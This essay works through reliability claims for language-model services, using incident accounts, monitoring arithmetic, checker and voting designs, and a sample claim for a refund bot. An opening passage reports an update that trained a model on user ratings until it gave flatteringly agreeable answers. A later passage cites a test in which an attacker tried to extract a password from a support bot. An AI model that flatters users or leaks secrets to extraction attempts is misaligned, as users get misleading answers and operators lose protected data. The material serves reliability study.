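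The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The test with users relied partly on the same kind of rating, so it was a poor way to detect the fault. OpenAI began the release on a Thursday and recognised the problem by Sunday. It edited the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

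A prompt edit can also pass weeks of testing and still do harm. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes an instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic saw no loss on the evals it had chosen and released the instruction on 16 April. While investigating complaints, it ran ablations on a broader set of evals, found a 3% drop on one of them, and withdrew the instruction on 20 April. If the drop was three percentage points, and results with and without the instruction differed on one case in ten, a paired comparison would need about 860 cases for an 80% chance of detecting it. A small eval set could easily miss such a drop even if it contained the right kind of task.

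Another Claude Code fault appeared only after a user left a session idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete old reasoning once when the user returned, but it deleted reasoning on every later turn, so Claude no longer had the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The bug went undetected through code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and employees' own use, and lasted from 26 March to 10 April. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version of Claude Code as customers.

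A third complaint was about a loss of capability that Anthropic had measured correctly. Its evals showed that lowering Claude Code's default reasoning effort made it slightly less capable but much faster. Anthropic thought users would accept the trade, but they didn't, and it reversed the change after five weeks.

Companies choose which incidents to explain, so these accounts can't show how often pre-release checks fail. But most of the faults probably affected far more than one request in 100,000, and companies with extensive evals still missed them before release.

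### What monitoring can detect

A retailer that handles a million requests a month and exactly meets its target makes ten errors a month. Most methods of monitoring a live system would detect few of them.

| Method | Requests covered in a month | Errors expected among them |
|---|---|---|
| Release to 1% of customers | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| A/B test with half the customers on each prompt | 500,000 per prompt | 5 per prompt |
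| Random review of 1,000 traces | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| User reports | 1,000,000 | 10, but customers report only some |

A staged release limits the damage from a bad prompt by giving it to a few customers first, though someone still has to notice the errors. If the new prompt fails once in 1,000 requests, a week at 1% of traffic causes about two errors, compared with 233 at full traffic. But at 1% of traffic, it would take 30 months to collect the 300,000 requests needed to support a claim of an error rate below one in 100,000.

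An A/B test randomly assigns customers to different prompts and compares the results. Even with perfect grading, the retailer would need about 2.4 million requests for each prompt to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of ten in a million from twenty in a million. That is nearly five months of its entire traffic. Anthropic recommends A/B tests for measuring outcomes such as whether users stay, but a prompt that approved undeserved refunds might do well on that measure.

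Random review doesn't depend on customers noticing an error, but someone who reads 1,000 traces a month has only a 1% chance of seeing one of the ten errors. The reader is much more likely to notice a large deterioration. If the error rate rose to 0.3%, or 3,000 errors a month, 1,000 traces would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

The retailer has to check every decision to find most of the ten errors. hamel.dev suggests using existing evals to screen live traces. The retailer could have code recalculate each decision from its order records overnight. If the code caught 70% of errors, it would find about seven of the ten, but it would also flag some correct decisions.

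User reports also cover all the traffic, but users don't report every error. Suppose five of the ten errors are wrong refusals, one in five of those customers complains, and nobody reports an undeserved refund. The retailer would then receive an average of one valid report a month, and none in 37% of months. Dividing valid reports by requests would give an error rate of one in a million, ten times too low. The retailer would also have to separate the valid reports from complaints by customers whom the model rightly refused. Anthropic had a similar problem in March 2026, when it struggled to distinguish reports of worse answers from the normal variation in feedback.

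The overnight check could help the retailer estimate how many errors go unreported. If customers had reported seven of 70 errors the code found over ten months, the reporting rate would be about 10%. This estimate assumes customers are as likely to report the errors the code finds as the ones it misses.

### What delay does

Late reports make a new version look better than it is. If every complaint takes three weeks to arrive, then 30 days after release the retailer has received complaints about only the first nine days' decisions. Those are about three-tenths of the errors from those 30 days that customers will eventually report, so the retailer should count errors by the date of the decision and leave the most recent decisions out of the estimate.

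Delay also increases the number of customers a fault affects. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, models a fault that engineers try to fix after each failure. If each failure gives them a 10% chance of diagnosing and repairing the fault, they need ten failures on average, and more occur while they work on the repair. For the retailer, a fault that affects one request in 100,000 would cause about 20 errors if the repair took a month. A fault that affects one in 1,000 would cause about 1,010 errors if the repair took a month and about 43 if it took a day.

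Bishop assumes that repairs don't introduce new faults, which is hard to guarantee when editing a prompt. Restoring the previous version is usually safer because its test results still apply if nothing else has changed.

### When the system is more reliable than the prompt

The retailer can tolerate a less reliable prompt if something else catches its errors. Suppose the prompt fails once in 1,000 requests and a checker, which could be code or another model, misses 1% of the errors. If the checker is equally likely to miss every kind of error, wrong decisions reach customers once in 100,000 requests (1/1,000 × 1/100).

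Now suppose the checker ignores gift cards, which cause a tenth of the errors. It misses all of those and 1% of the rest:

0.0001 × 1 + 0.0009 × 0.01 = 0.000109

That is about one error in 9,000 requests, or 109 errors a month instead of ten. Even if the checker caught all the others, 100 a month would remain.

The retailer could make this mistake by measuring the checker's 1% miss rate on planted errors that didn't involve gift cards. Testing the checker on the prompt's real errors would probably reveal the gap. But by the rule of three, the checker would have to catch about 300 real errors without missing one to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses less than 1% of them. At one error per 1,000 requests, collecting 300 errors takes about 300,000 requests, as many as testing the whole system directly.

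The checker will also reject some correct decisions. If it sends 1% of them to staff, the staff will have about 10,000 extra requests to decide each month. If staff get 1% of those wrong, they will add about 100 errors a month, ten times the retailer's allowance.

Bishop roughly estimates from the evidence that combining different programs in safety-critical systems reduces dangerous failures at most a hundredfold, with perhaps another tenfold reduction from people intervening under stress. The retailer's checker would have to provide the full hundredfold reduction.

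### Why repeated runs can share a mistake

The retailer could instead run the prompt three times and take the majority decision. If each run fails independently with probability p, the probability that at least two fail is 3p² − 2p³. For p = 1/1,000, that is about three in a million, well within the target. But voting doesn't correct mistakes that the model makes every time. If those are a tenth of the errors, at least one request in 10,000 will still fail.

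Butler and Finelli objected to the same assumption in aircraft software. Designers hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, the versions would fail on different inputs and a vote would hide each version's mistakes. Engineers can isolate hardware components electrically, but programming errors come from human reasoning, and different people may make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson's 27 versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

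A long test may not reveal this dependence. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together about three times in ten billion hours, but the actual rate is once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers would have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which was infeasible for aircraft. The retailer can do this by putting 300,000 requests through the complete system, with every vote and check.

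Runs of one model share the same training and prompt, so they are probably less independent than programs written by separate teams. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol had several copies of a model vote on each answer, and generated a new answer if too few approved. In one test, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a maths problem, and six voters cut the failure rate from 62% to 15.6%. In the other, an attacker tried to extract a password from a customer-service bot, and the voters cut the failure rate from 22% to 3.2%.

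Watts and Sokol's simpler formula predicted that enough checkers could reduce failures to one in a trillion for 41 to 50 times the cost of an unchecked answer. That prediction extrapolates far beyond the rates they measured. The formula assumes that all bad answers are equally likely to be approved, but the more convincing ones get through more often. It predicted a failure rate of 2.2% on the password task, below the measured 3.2%. A second formula, which allowed for differences in how convincing bad answers are, predicted 4.2%. Even under the second formula, failure rates can become arbitrarily low only if some good answer is more likely to be approved than every bad one. Watts and Sokol accept that nobody can entirely guarantee this.

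A system can also decline to answer when its attempts disagree. In *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025) generated 100 programs for each problem, ran them on the same inputs and grouped those that gave identical outputs. Their system returned a program only if the largest group was big enough. On LiveCodeBench, this cut the error rate of returned programs from about 65% to 2%, but the system answered only 36.8% of the problems.

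With a stricter threshold, the system made no errors but answered only 33 of the problems (15.6%). With so few answers, the upper confidence bound on the error rate is still about 9%. Even that bound is optimistic, because Ravuri and Amarasinghe chose the threshold using the same problems.

Agreement was least useful when many attempts misread a problem in the same way. On HumanEval, four wrong programs had enough agreement to pass, all because of misreadings. Adding one clarifying sentence to each problem led the model to correct solutions. The retailer could likewise define "arrived damaged", because three runs that use the same wrong definition will agree.

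### Writing a reliability claim

Zhao's example is a claim about a customer-support service that answers billing questions but can't change accounts. Each billing dispute counts as one unit, even if it takes several messages. Only serious failures count, such as materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account information or a false report that the dispute is settled. The operator accepts a particular version of the service for a particular group of customers only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of serious failures is below 2.5%. The operator also sets a review date and lists the changes that would require an earlier reassessment.

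In Zhao's illustration, the estimated failure rate is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%. The true rate may be below the 2.5% limit, but the evidence doesn't support acceptance because the upper bound is above it. About 12 serious failures in 670 independent conversations would give these figures. If the observed rate stayed at 1.8%, the operator would need about 1,400 conversations to bring the upper bound below 2.5%.

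A claim for the refund service might read:

> Version 14 of the refund service wrongly approves or refuses fewer than one in 100,000 of the requests it decides without staff. This is a 95% upper confidence bound for the retailer's customers and their mix of requests from September to November 2026. It is based on 316,000 independent, randomly drawn requests with no confirmed errors, and assumes that the grader catches at least 95% of wrong decisions. Version 14 includes the prompt, the dated model release, the order lookup and the output checks, and sends at most 1% of requests to staff. The claim covers wrong decisions of any value, but excludes unclear explanations and customers who try to deceive the system. It expires on 1 March 2027, or earlier if the service or the refund policy changes, gift cards appear in more than 0.2% of requests, or customers report four confirmed errors in a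 month.

The test uses 316,000 requests instead of 300,000 because the grader may miss one error in 20. The limit of four reports assumes, as before, that customers report one error in ten. If the error rate were exactly one in 100,000, the retailer would expect about one valid report a month and would receive four or more in only about 2% of months. A single confirmed error is therefore not a reason to withdraw the claim.

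At one cent a request, repeating the test costs $3,160. Repeating it every three months to keep the claim current would cost less than $13,000 a year, plus the work of determining the correct decisions.
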